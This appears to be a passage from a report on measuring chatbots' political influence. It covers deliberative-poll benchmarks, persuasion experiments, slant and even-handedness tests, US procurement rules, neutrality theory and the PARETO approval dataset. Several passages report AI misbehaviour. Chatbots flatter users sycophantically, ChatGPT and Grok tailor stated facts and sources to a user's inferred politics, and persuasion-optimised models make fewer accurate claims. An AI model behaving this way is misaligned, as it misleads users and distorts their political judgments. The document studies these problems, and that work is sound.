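Something like this may have happened in the experiment, on a much smaller scale. The standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 for the proposals on US policy and by 0.10 for those on chatbots. Deliberation had lowered it by 0.13.

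The rise was statistically significant when Hewitt and colleagues compared ratings before and after the conversations (*p* < 0.01), but not when they compared the rise with the change in the travel group (*p* = 0.07). The second comparison is the better test because it removes any change that comes from answering the same questions twice. So there is only weak evidence that the conversations pushed opinions apart, though the conversations clearly did not draw opinions together as deliberation had.

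Similarly, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but did not measurably change after the chats (+0.03, *p* = 0.71). Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

They suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, since a chatbot may agree with its user more readily than a political opponent would, but they did not test this. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites Cheng and colleagues' finding that sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did, which makes the explanation plausible.

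Sycophancy is unlikely to explain everything, though. The shifts also matched the polls when Hewitt and colleagues looked at each party's supporters separately, which would be surprising if the models had merely agreed with everyone.

Another possible cause is that everyone at a deliberative poll reads the same briefing, while a chatbot user sees only the arguments raised in one conversation. Researchers could test this by giving some users the poll's briefing before they chat. If those users' opinions converged, the missing briefing would be a better explanation than sycophancy.

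### Whether a fair procedure is enough

DeliberationBench is based on the idea that people who disagree about an issue, such as car-free streets, might still agree that a debate is fair if participants are drawn by lot, the briefing is balanced and experts from both sides take part. They would then have a reason to respect the change of opinion that followed, even if it went against their own view. Hewitt and colleagues infer that a chatbot that changes opinions in the same way as such a debate is probably influencing people acceptably, unless there is other evidence to the contrary.

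The idea works better for the poll than for the chatbot. A deliberative poll earns trust through the way its discussions are run, but the benchmark doesn't examine the chatbot's conversations. Hewitt and colleagues call it procedural because its standard comes from a fair procedure, though it compares only the resulting changes in opinion. Suppose residents at a poll turn against the plan after hearing from a taxi driver and a traffic engineer. A chatbot could produce the same shift by inventing an accident statistic, and the benchmark would count it as a match.

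Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the same shift can have a different cause, and they say developers should not train models to score well on the benchmark. When Hackenburg and colleagues used software to select the replies most likely to change opinions, their open models became 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. A model trained to reproduce the poll shifts might likewise learn to say whatever moves people in the desired direction, whether or not it is true.

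The benchmark is more useful for spotting possible problems with a model's influence than for showing that there are none. If deliberation made people warier of human-like chatbots but a company's own chatbot made them more favorable towards such chatbots, somebody should read the transcripts. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, especially when the company stands to gain. They accept that the chatbot may sometimes be the better influence, for example because it supplied information that the poll lacked.

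The polls have their own weaknesses as a standard. Hewitt and colleagues concede that nobody can choose the briefing material from a wholly neutral position. They add that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and may not suit other traditions. All of their data come from the United States. Polls also go out of date, and they left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

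Opinions formed at a deliberative poll may not last, either. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, says that participants in America in One Room became more moderate in the short run but eventually went back to their old views. But *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues) found in a survey about a year later that participants' voting intentions differed from the control group's. DeliberationBench uses opinions from the end of the event. If many of those opinions had reverted a year later, it is unclear why a chatbot should be judged against them.

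### Opposing arguments as a way to change minds

The official wants to limit a chatbot's influence, but other people want chatbots to present opposing views because such views can change minds. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) tested whether they do, with 1,035 Americans. Participants rated their opinions on gun regulation, the budget deficit, energy policy and the war in Ukraine on an 11-point scale. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's opinion that was furthest from the middle of the scale. One version was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's view and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

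People who heard counter-arguments ended up with less extreme opinions than the control group, whether the chatbot was considerate (*d* = 0.27) or blunt (*d* = 0.28). But those who talked to the considerate version felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them than those who talked to the blunt one did (*d* = 0.55). The control group was essential because people who have just given their most extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever happens in between.

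Hruschka and Appel measured polarization as distance from the middle of the scale, which makes the midpoint their standard for a good opinion. Walter also counted movement towards the middle as success. By this standard, a resident who went from full support for car-free streets to full opposition would count as unchanged, since both positions are five points from the middle. A move to the middle would count as success even if the extreme opinion was the right one. Hruschka and Appel partly address this by choosing issues on which they thought compromise was reasonable. They warn against depolarizing a dispute in which one side's position is racist, for example.

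Hruschka and Appel's measure can also give a different result from DeliberationBench. Suppose a chatbot moves one resident from 10 to 9 and another from 0 to 1. Their measure would count both changes as successes, but the average would stay at 5, so DeliberationBench's main comparison would show no influence.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. They varied whether the chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant.

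Kim and colleagues compared the other groups with people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. Affective polarization, which averaged 47.5 points before the conversations, fell by 5.3 points more when a chatbot from the other party agreed with the participant, mainly because people felt warmer towards that party. It fell by 3.1 points more when a chatbot from the participant's own party disagreed, mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. Participants found these mismatched conversations less satisfying, and most of the effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later.

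The participants' own positions on the issue did not measurably change, but a chatbot posing as a party member changed how they felt about the parties. Measuring only their positions would have missed this influence, which the official might well object to.

It is not clear why opinions moved in Hruschka and Appel's experiments but not in this one. One possible reason is that Hruschka and Appel's chatbot had to argue against the participant's most extreme view for at least six messages, while Kim and colleagues' conversations lasted at most four exchanges.

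People's beliefs about a chatbot also affect how far it persuades them. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to talk participants out of the belief truthfully. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was biased against their party and saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the opposing party.

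These participants changed their minds 28% less than people who saw no warning. Among them, 22% abandoned the belief completely, compared with 34% without the warning. They stayed interested in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more.

The warning helped preserve beliefs that were mistaken by the economists' standard, though it might have preserved accurate ones if the chatbot had been misleading. DeliberationBench can't measure this effect because its participants didn't know which model they were using. People usually do know outside an experiment, so a model with a reputation for political slant may influence people who oppose that slant less than the benchmark suggests.

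### What a test of persuasion needs

To test a chatbot ahead of the car-free vote, the official would need to survey residents' opinions before and after they use it. Recording each resident's answers separately would show whether opinions spread out or drew together, as well as how the average moved. Another survey some weeks later would show whether the change was likely to last until the vote.

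The right control group depends on the complaint. Comparison with a group that chats about travel shows the effect of discussing the plan at all. To find the effect of hearing only one side, the official would need a group that gets a balanced answer about the plan.

Velez and colleagues made a comparison of this kind before their main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot told either to present it favourably or to weigh its pros and cons. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This is close to what the official wants to know, although the effect might be larger or smaller for car-free streets.

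Velez and colleagues also recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. The official could ask a sample of residents to share their chatbot conversations from the weeks before the vote. Without that data, the official could infer little about the effect on the result of the vote, even from a large effect in an experiment.

Someone also has to check the chatbot's claims. Hewitt and colleagues asked users how accurate the chatbot seemed, but users who are new to a subject can't easily judge that. Checking each claim would still miss a chatbot that told residents only the arguments for the plan, all of them true, so the testers should also record which arguments each resident saw.

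The official should publish the standard before seeing the results. Otherwise, if support for the plan rose, supporters could call the change informed opinion, opponents could call it manipulation, and the test couldn't settle the dispute. For beliefs about ambulance access, the standard can be whether they are true. No existing deliberative poll covers the city's streets, so the city could hold its own to set the standard for opinions about the plan as a whole.

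## Tests of political slant and even-handedness

Most developers and governments that worry about political influence examine a chatbot's answers for *slant*, the degree to which raters see an answer as favouring one political side. This is quicker than surveying residents before and after they use the chatbot, which takes weeks. Some testers ask members of the public which party an answer favours. Anthropic compares a model's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, checks each answer against a list of faults.

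### Asking the public which side an answer favours

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans. Participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and made 180,126 judgments in total. This is the Model Slant study, from which OvertonBench took some of its questions.

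A model succeeds if readers see no lean towards either party. People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One widely used model seemed left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

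Both parties saw the slant. If only Republicans had seen it, the result might have been better evidence about Republicans than about the models. Westwood and colleagues also doubt that people were mistaking facts for slant, because most of the questions were about trade-offs between values. That risk would be greater on a factual question. For example, a resident who wrongly believes that car-free streets keep ambulances out might see a correct answer as propaganda for the plan. Westwood and colleagues recommend using perceived slant as one criterion among several.

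They also tried to reduce the slant by instructing models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, readers saw them as more neutral, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models. But an answer can look neutral because it presents both sides well or because it makes few definite claims, and a slant rating does not distinguish between the two.

### Giving opposite sides the same request

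Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Both requests in a pair are for the same kind of help, but from opposing political perspectives, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. The tasks include persuasive essays, analysis, stories and jokes.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grades the answers. The main score, *even-handedness*, measures whether both answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly. The grader also records whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused the request.

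Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic treats as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect results, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to the lack of one.

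Even-handedness here is a form of steerable pluralism, because the model has to serve each side equally well on request. If one campaign asks for five hundred leaflets in favour of car-free streets and its opponents ask for five hundred against, a model that writes both sets equally well gets full marks for even-handedness, even though no leaflet mentions the other side's case. The separate score for opposing views is closer to what a reader experiences. The highest score on that measure was 46%, for Claude Opus 4.1, though many of the requests were for persuasive writing, where the user may not want counterarguments.

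Anthropic says Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise. Its evaluation does not show that Claude can do this, because the people who hold those views did not judge the answers.

The choice of grader had a modest effect. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in some of the disagreements, GPT-5 passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, so some graders will accept a bland answer as fair.

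### Marking an answer for listed faults

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged versions include claims that border policy is racist (liberal) or that the country is being invaded (conservative).

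GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the political stance in the user's question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue that has several legitimate ones, unless the user asked for one side
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

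OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses such as recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred is about politics, up to 1% of political responses could show signs of bias, and if one in a thousand is, up to 10% could. The official who polices the car-free referendum would need to know the share among political responses.

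Both companies' scores date from autumn 2025, and both have since released newer models. OpenAI also wrote the questions, the example answers and the definition of a valid refusal, so a good score shows that a model meets OpenAI's own idea of objectivity.

### Limiting influence without observing readers

The main aim of these tests is to limit one-sided persuasion. Anthropic argues that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it gives some views an unfair advantage. Companies also want public trust. OpenAI says ChatGPT is useful for exploring ideas only if people trust it to be objective.

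Trust in a chatbot can work against the aim of limiting persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people changed their minds less after reading that ChatGPT was biased against their party. A reputation for neutrality might therefore make a chatbot more persuasive, including on topics where it is slanted.

Unlike DeliberationBench, none of these tests measures whether readers' opinions change. Westwood and colleagues had participants read the answers, but asked them to judge slant. The tests would therefore fail a slanted answer that convinces nobody and pass a fair-sounding one that changes thousands of votes.

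A chatbot can also pass these tests without helping anybody. Suppose a resident asks whether the city should adopt the car-free plan, and the chatbot replies that a car-free street is one that private cars may not use. Readers would probably see no slant in this reply because it favours neither side, but it would leave the student with nothing to write about. Anthropic and OpenAI both count refusals, which makes it harder to pass by refusing to answer. But this reply is not quite a refusal, so whether it failed would depend on how strict the grader was.

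### Verdicts that depend on the task

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots 30 political questions and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments. The share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 50% for Arya, which the social media platform Gab says it built on conservative principles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

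The newspaper's instructions limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a repeat of the test with these restrictions removed one by one.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
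| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No special instructions, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excludes questions on which few people hold one of the two positions, such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The newspaper treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer to that question, though most Republicans would probably reject it.

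The model is the same in every row, so most of the newspaper's result for GPT-5.5 came from the instructions and the choice of questions. A 30-word answer has little room for a second side. Some slant remained under the conditions in the last row. GPT-5.5 gave both sides' arguments 81.1% of the time, but under stricter grading 72.6% of its answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Checking only whether both sides appear misses answers that present both and then favour one. Language models did this grading too, with some manual checks by the author.

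*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing tasks instead of questions before the Swedish parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. The study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as writing speeches, opinion pieces and social media captions. Each combination had a neutral version, a version that called the proposal a good idea and a version that called it a bad idea. Six models received 24,717 requests each, or 148,302 in total.

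Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each text into one of six categories: only for the proposal, mostly for, neutral, mostly against, only against, or refusal. Bruinsma and colleagues had not yet finished checking its labels against human ones. They say a model has a clear tendency on a proposal if at least half of its texts fall into one category. The table shows how many proposals had each tendency when the request was neutral.

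| Model | Only in favour | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 |

By this measure, OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six. A few weeks earlier, the newspaper had found another OpenAI model the most one-sided. The proposals included both higher taxes on the rich and faster construction of nuclear power, so an answer "in favour" was not necessarily left-wing.

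Some of the supposedly neutral requests were not neutral, either. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that wrote the essay would count as one-sided, while a model that wrote a balanced discussion would count as neutral despite not doing what the user asked. In Anthropic's test, the balanced discussion could lower the model's score.

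To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues gave each text a value from 2 (only in favour) to −2 (only against) and averaged the values. Asked about introducing a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts worth 2, one worth 1, 25 worth 0, 17 worth −1 and 20 worth −2. It also refused three times, which the average leaves out:

(11 × 2 + 1 − 17 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged 0.83. Grok scored 1.22 on whether health and school staff should have to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. Grok also gave more support than the others to deporting dual citizens and imprisoning children. But individual texts varied more than these averages show. Grok wrote 12 texts in favour of a third legal gender, 37 against and 25 neutral, so a voter who asked once could have received any of the three positions.

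All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the largest party, but the differences between parties were too small to rule out chance. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents the result as evidence that the models favour no party.

The measure makes that conclusion easier to reach. Each party has a value of −2, −1, 1 or 2 on every proposal, never 0, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party took the mildest positions. The actual distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. A model's average closeness to a party reflects how strongly the party words its views as well as what those views are.

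University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reaches a different conclusion using a questionnaire that helps voters find a matching candidate. Several chatbots took it, and all came out at or left of the centre. A questionnaire forces a model to choose, while a writing task lets it discuss both sides. Developers who want to show that a model is unbiased and critics who want to show the opposite can each find a test that supports them.

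### What the US government requires of vendors

That choice of test matters for companies that sell to the US government. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. In December the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending, explained how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025).

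"Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whose answers are not skewed towards an ideology. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them, so a model may still write a one-sided speech for an official who asks for one.

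Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* lists an acceptable use policy and "model, system, and/or data cards" among the items agencies must request. The cards summarise the model's training, the risks the developer identified and the model's benchmark scores. Agencies need enough information to judge whether a model complies, but ExecutiveGov reports that they should avoid forcing vendors to reveal model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

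Government Executive (2025) reports that the rules also cover existing contracts, which agencies have to review and modify. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their own policies. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the memo to its purchasing.

The ban on partisan judgments concerns developers' intent, but the available tests measure what models write. A model can lean left because of its training data even if nobody intended it, and an answer that looks balanced doesn't prove that nobody interfered. Details of the training process could be better evidence of intent than a benchmark score. The description of the cards calls for scores without specifying a benchmark, so OpenAI could cite its own figure of under 0.01% while a critic cited the newspaper's 80%.

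The two principles can also conflict. If the evidence on a disputed policy mostly supports one party's position, a truthful answer may look partisan. An answer can also treat both parties fairly and still be wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI that checked four chatbots for accuracy and choice of sources as well as bias. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained at least one factual error, which a test of slant alone would not count.

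### Different answers for different users

In all the tests so far, the user has no history with the chatbot. In ordinary use, someone may send several messages that hint at their politics before asking a political question. *AI Pandering* (March 2026) examined whether ChatGPT and Grok then give different people different information.

The researchers had language models pose as chatbot users with various political outlooks. These simulated users never stated their ideology but revealed it over several messages about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots agreed more with what each user seemed to believe, and they recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the view the user had started with.

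The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. The chatbots sometimes encouraged users to act on those views. Simulated users may reveal their politics more consistently than real people, so the rates might be lower in practice. The researchers also looked for the pattern in a collection of real conversations.

A chatbot can be sycophantic by tailoring its answers to the ideology it infers a user has, and a single test question can miss this. Suppose a chatbot tells supporters of the car-free plan that traffic will certainly fall and tells opponents that nobody knows. A tester who asks once, in a fresh conversation, might get a careful summary of the evidence.

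Anthropic's paired requests might not reveal the problem, because a chatbot that argues equally well for whichever side is asking can score highly on even-handedness. OpenAI's test comes closer, because it varies the political slant of the question and penalises answers that amplify it. But the slant is in a single message worded to provoke, while the simulated users in *AI Pandering* revealed their views gradually. To detect the problem, the official would have to ask the chatbot the same final question after different conversations and compare the answers, especially the stated facts. Bruinsma says the Swedish team also wants to study how a user's history changes the answers.

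### Why full neutrality is out of reach

Each of these tests depends on some idea of what a neutral answer would look like. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no answer can be fully neutral.

Their argument starts from the political spectrum, which has no neutral midpoint because the moderates between left and right also hold a political position. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. If a chatbot refuses to discuss car-free streets, for example, it helps the side with more money to campaign. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject.

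Neutrality is also hard to verify. A tester who judges an answer by its consequences can't know all of them, and one who judges by intent can't directly observe what the developer intended. The second problem applies directly to the US rules on intentional bias. Fisher and colleagues add that people with political views produce the training data and rate the answers, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

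The technical argument is weaker than the others, because better methods might reduce those biases. None of the arguments shows that all answers are equally slanted. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some of these apply to a single output, some to everything one system does, and one to all the AI systems in use.

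| Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users get no help |
| Avoidance | It gives related information but no direct answer | Users may be confused |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Somebody must decide what is reasonable, and answers get long |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the bias | The bias can still influence readers |
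| Uniform neutrality | It answers alike whoever is asking | No personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own bias | Users see fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases | Knowing about a bias does not remove its effect |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases compete | Users face contradictory answers |

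Fisher and colleagues rate each approximation of political neutrality on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. Uniform neutrality does well on four of the five, and each of the others does well on three.

Reasonable pluralism is close to Overton pluralism. The chatbots in *AI Pandering* violated uniform neutrality, which requires about the same answer for every user, but satisfied reflective neutrality, which counts mirroring each user's politics as success. That makes reflective neutrality a poor choice for the official, though a customer who wants a like-minded assistant might prefer it. It is also hard to defend for factual questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe, because the correct answer doesn't depend on the user's views.

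For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that breaks a model's leanings down by dimension, such as economic and social issues, with separate labels for different countries. Such a label suits the mixed evidence better than a single score. A label for Grok 4.3 could report the unusual positions it takes in Swedish on migration and gender, alongside its many left-leaning answers in the American newspaper's test.

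The best choice also varies by question. Fisher and colleagues decided how a model should respond to each kind of question, then tested four models, all since replaced. For political opinions, they wanted several viewpoints or an answer with its bias labelled, and GPT-4o gave several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. For questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of them and avoided answering another 16.7%. A test that rewarded balance on every question would have counted most of Claude's answers about rights as successes, including any that presented arguments for slavery alongside arguments against it.

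## PARETO: answers that both sides of a dispute approve

Fisher and colleagues looked for ways to approximate neutrality. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Jonathan Stray, David Zhai Yang and colleagues first asked what neutrality is for. Their answer comes from conflict mediation, where a mediator stays neutral so that both sides keep trusting the process. A neutral chatbot would be a source of information that opponents trust equally, so that they don't each retreat to their own sources. The researchers don't want every AI system to be neutral, and they accept that there are good arguments for systems built for advocacy.

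This purpose is closest to collective decision-making, because the two halves of a city will struggle to settle a dispute if they start from different information. It also relates to persuasion, since each side has to accept that the chatbot presented the other side's case fairly. It doesn't match any of the four aims exactly.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, rejected two standards for neutrality: truthfulness alone, and having no effect on how people vote. A chatbot trained to have no effect would learn to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds. Stray preferred Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which an article is neutral if the main parties to a dispute can agree that it presents their views accurately and as fully as the context permits.

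### Equal approval, as high as possible

The definition starts with two scores for each answer, one for the approval it gets from each side. One answer *dominates* another if at least one side likes it more and neither side likes it less. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of answers that no other answer dominates. *Maximum equal approval* is the point on the frontier where both sides approve equally. If *P(x)* is the frontier for a question *x*, and *s₁* and *s₂* are the two sides' scores for an answer *y*, the best answer is:

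y* = the y in P(x) with the smallest |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose supporters and opponents of the car-free plan rate five answers from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the case for the plan | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Only the case against it | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Both cases, well argued | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Both cases, vaguely argued | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.01 | No |
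| A refusal | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | No |

The vague answer has a smaller gap than the well-argued answer that gives both cases, but both sides like it less, so it is dominated. The refusal has no gap, but both sides prefer almost any other answer. The case for the plan is on the frontier because no other answer pleases supporters as much, but opponents like it much less than supporters do. The well-argued answer that gives both cases is the best of the five.

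In theory, small changes of wording make the frontier a nearly continuous line, with exactly one point where both sides approve equally. But researchers know only the answers they have tested, and a sixth answer that scored 0.75 with both sides would remove the current winner from the frontier.

### Twenty disputes and eight kinds of answer

Stray and colleagues built the PARETO dataset around 20 American policy disputes, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each dispute, they adapted a common survey question that divides people into two sides. They also took ten prompts per issue from Reddit, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. In one neutral prompt, the writer asks for opinions on gun control. In a charged one, the writer asks people who wanted to ban trans women from the Olympics where all the predicted gold medals are.

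Each of the 200 prompts received eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer from each side's perspective and one balanced answer. The balanced answer had a short opening, two paragraphs of equal length, one for each side, and a closing on the trade-offs. Each side came first in half of the balanced answers.

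The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States through Prolific. Participants stated their position on four issues and read one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements about the answer and the AI, which produced 208,152 ratings.

The main results measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response". "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average slightly below "agree", and does not mean that 68% of people approved.

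Only about 19 people read each answer, and the researchers averaged the scores over all the prompts on each issue. So although the formula defines the best answer to a single question, the results show which of the eight kinds of answer did best on each issue.

### The balanced answer and its cost

| Kind of answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the best answer |
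|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |

The balanced answer was the best on 12 of the 20 issues, and the difference in approval between the two sides was below 5% on average. Other formulas for imbalance barely changed the result, with one moving a single issue from Gemini's count to Claude's. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The top answers reached 0.70 on hate speech and school vouchers but scored lower on abortion and healthcare.

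Readers liked the balanced answer about 8% less than an answer that argued for their own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, at 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Because both sides had equal space, the researchers attribute these gaps to readers who objected to seeing the other side included at all.

A developer might care more about the comparison with GPT-5.4's default answer, since the same model wrote both. Balancing the answer raised approval among conservatives from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered it among liberals from 0.72 to 0.69.

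Liberals liked the default answers of four of the five models more than conservatives did, and the gap was largest for GPT-5.4. Grok's average gap was only 0.01, the same as the balanced answer's, so a test of overall lean alone would rate the two the same. But both sides liked Grok's answers less than the balanced answer. Grok also had large gaps on individual issues that offset each other in the average. Liberals liked its answers more on abortion and basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other models' gaps also varied by issue, and on school vouchers and hate speech, conservatives liked most default answers more than liberals did.

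Dividing people by issue rather than by party mattered because most participants took a mix of liberal and conservative positions, even though they were asked about only four issues. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty followed the left–right divide only loosely.

Answers to charged prompts scored significantly lower than answers to neutral ones. The quality of the answers may not fully explain the gap, because participants saw the prompt above the answer, and a hostile prompt could lower a reader's opinion of the answer.

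### What people disliked

Participants also explained what they liked or disliked about each answer, and a language model sorted their comments by reason. Of the people who read balanced answers, 4% gave them very low ratings, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones.

Those 4% left roughly 150 comments. In 45% of these, participants complained that the answer was one-sided, even though each side had a paragraph of the same length. This fits the *hostile media effect*, the tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, but GPT-5.4 may also have picked weak arguments for their side. In about 10%, participants complained of false balance. One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Participants called the balanced answer unclear in 20% of the comments, compared with 10% for disliked default answers.

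Among readers who liked the balanced answers, 66% praised the balance, but only 9% mentioned learning of a new perspective. This is weak evidence about understanding, since people may learn something without mentioning it. Still, a student who wants to know why anyone opposes the car-free plan needs more than a fair tone. Readers who liked the balanced answers also praised accuracy less often than those who liked the default answers (13% against 24%), perhaps because presenting two cases in 150 words leaves little room for evidence.

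### Fairness, inclusion and plain approval

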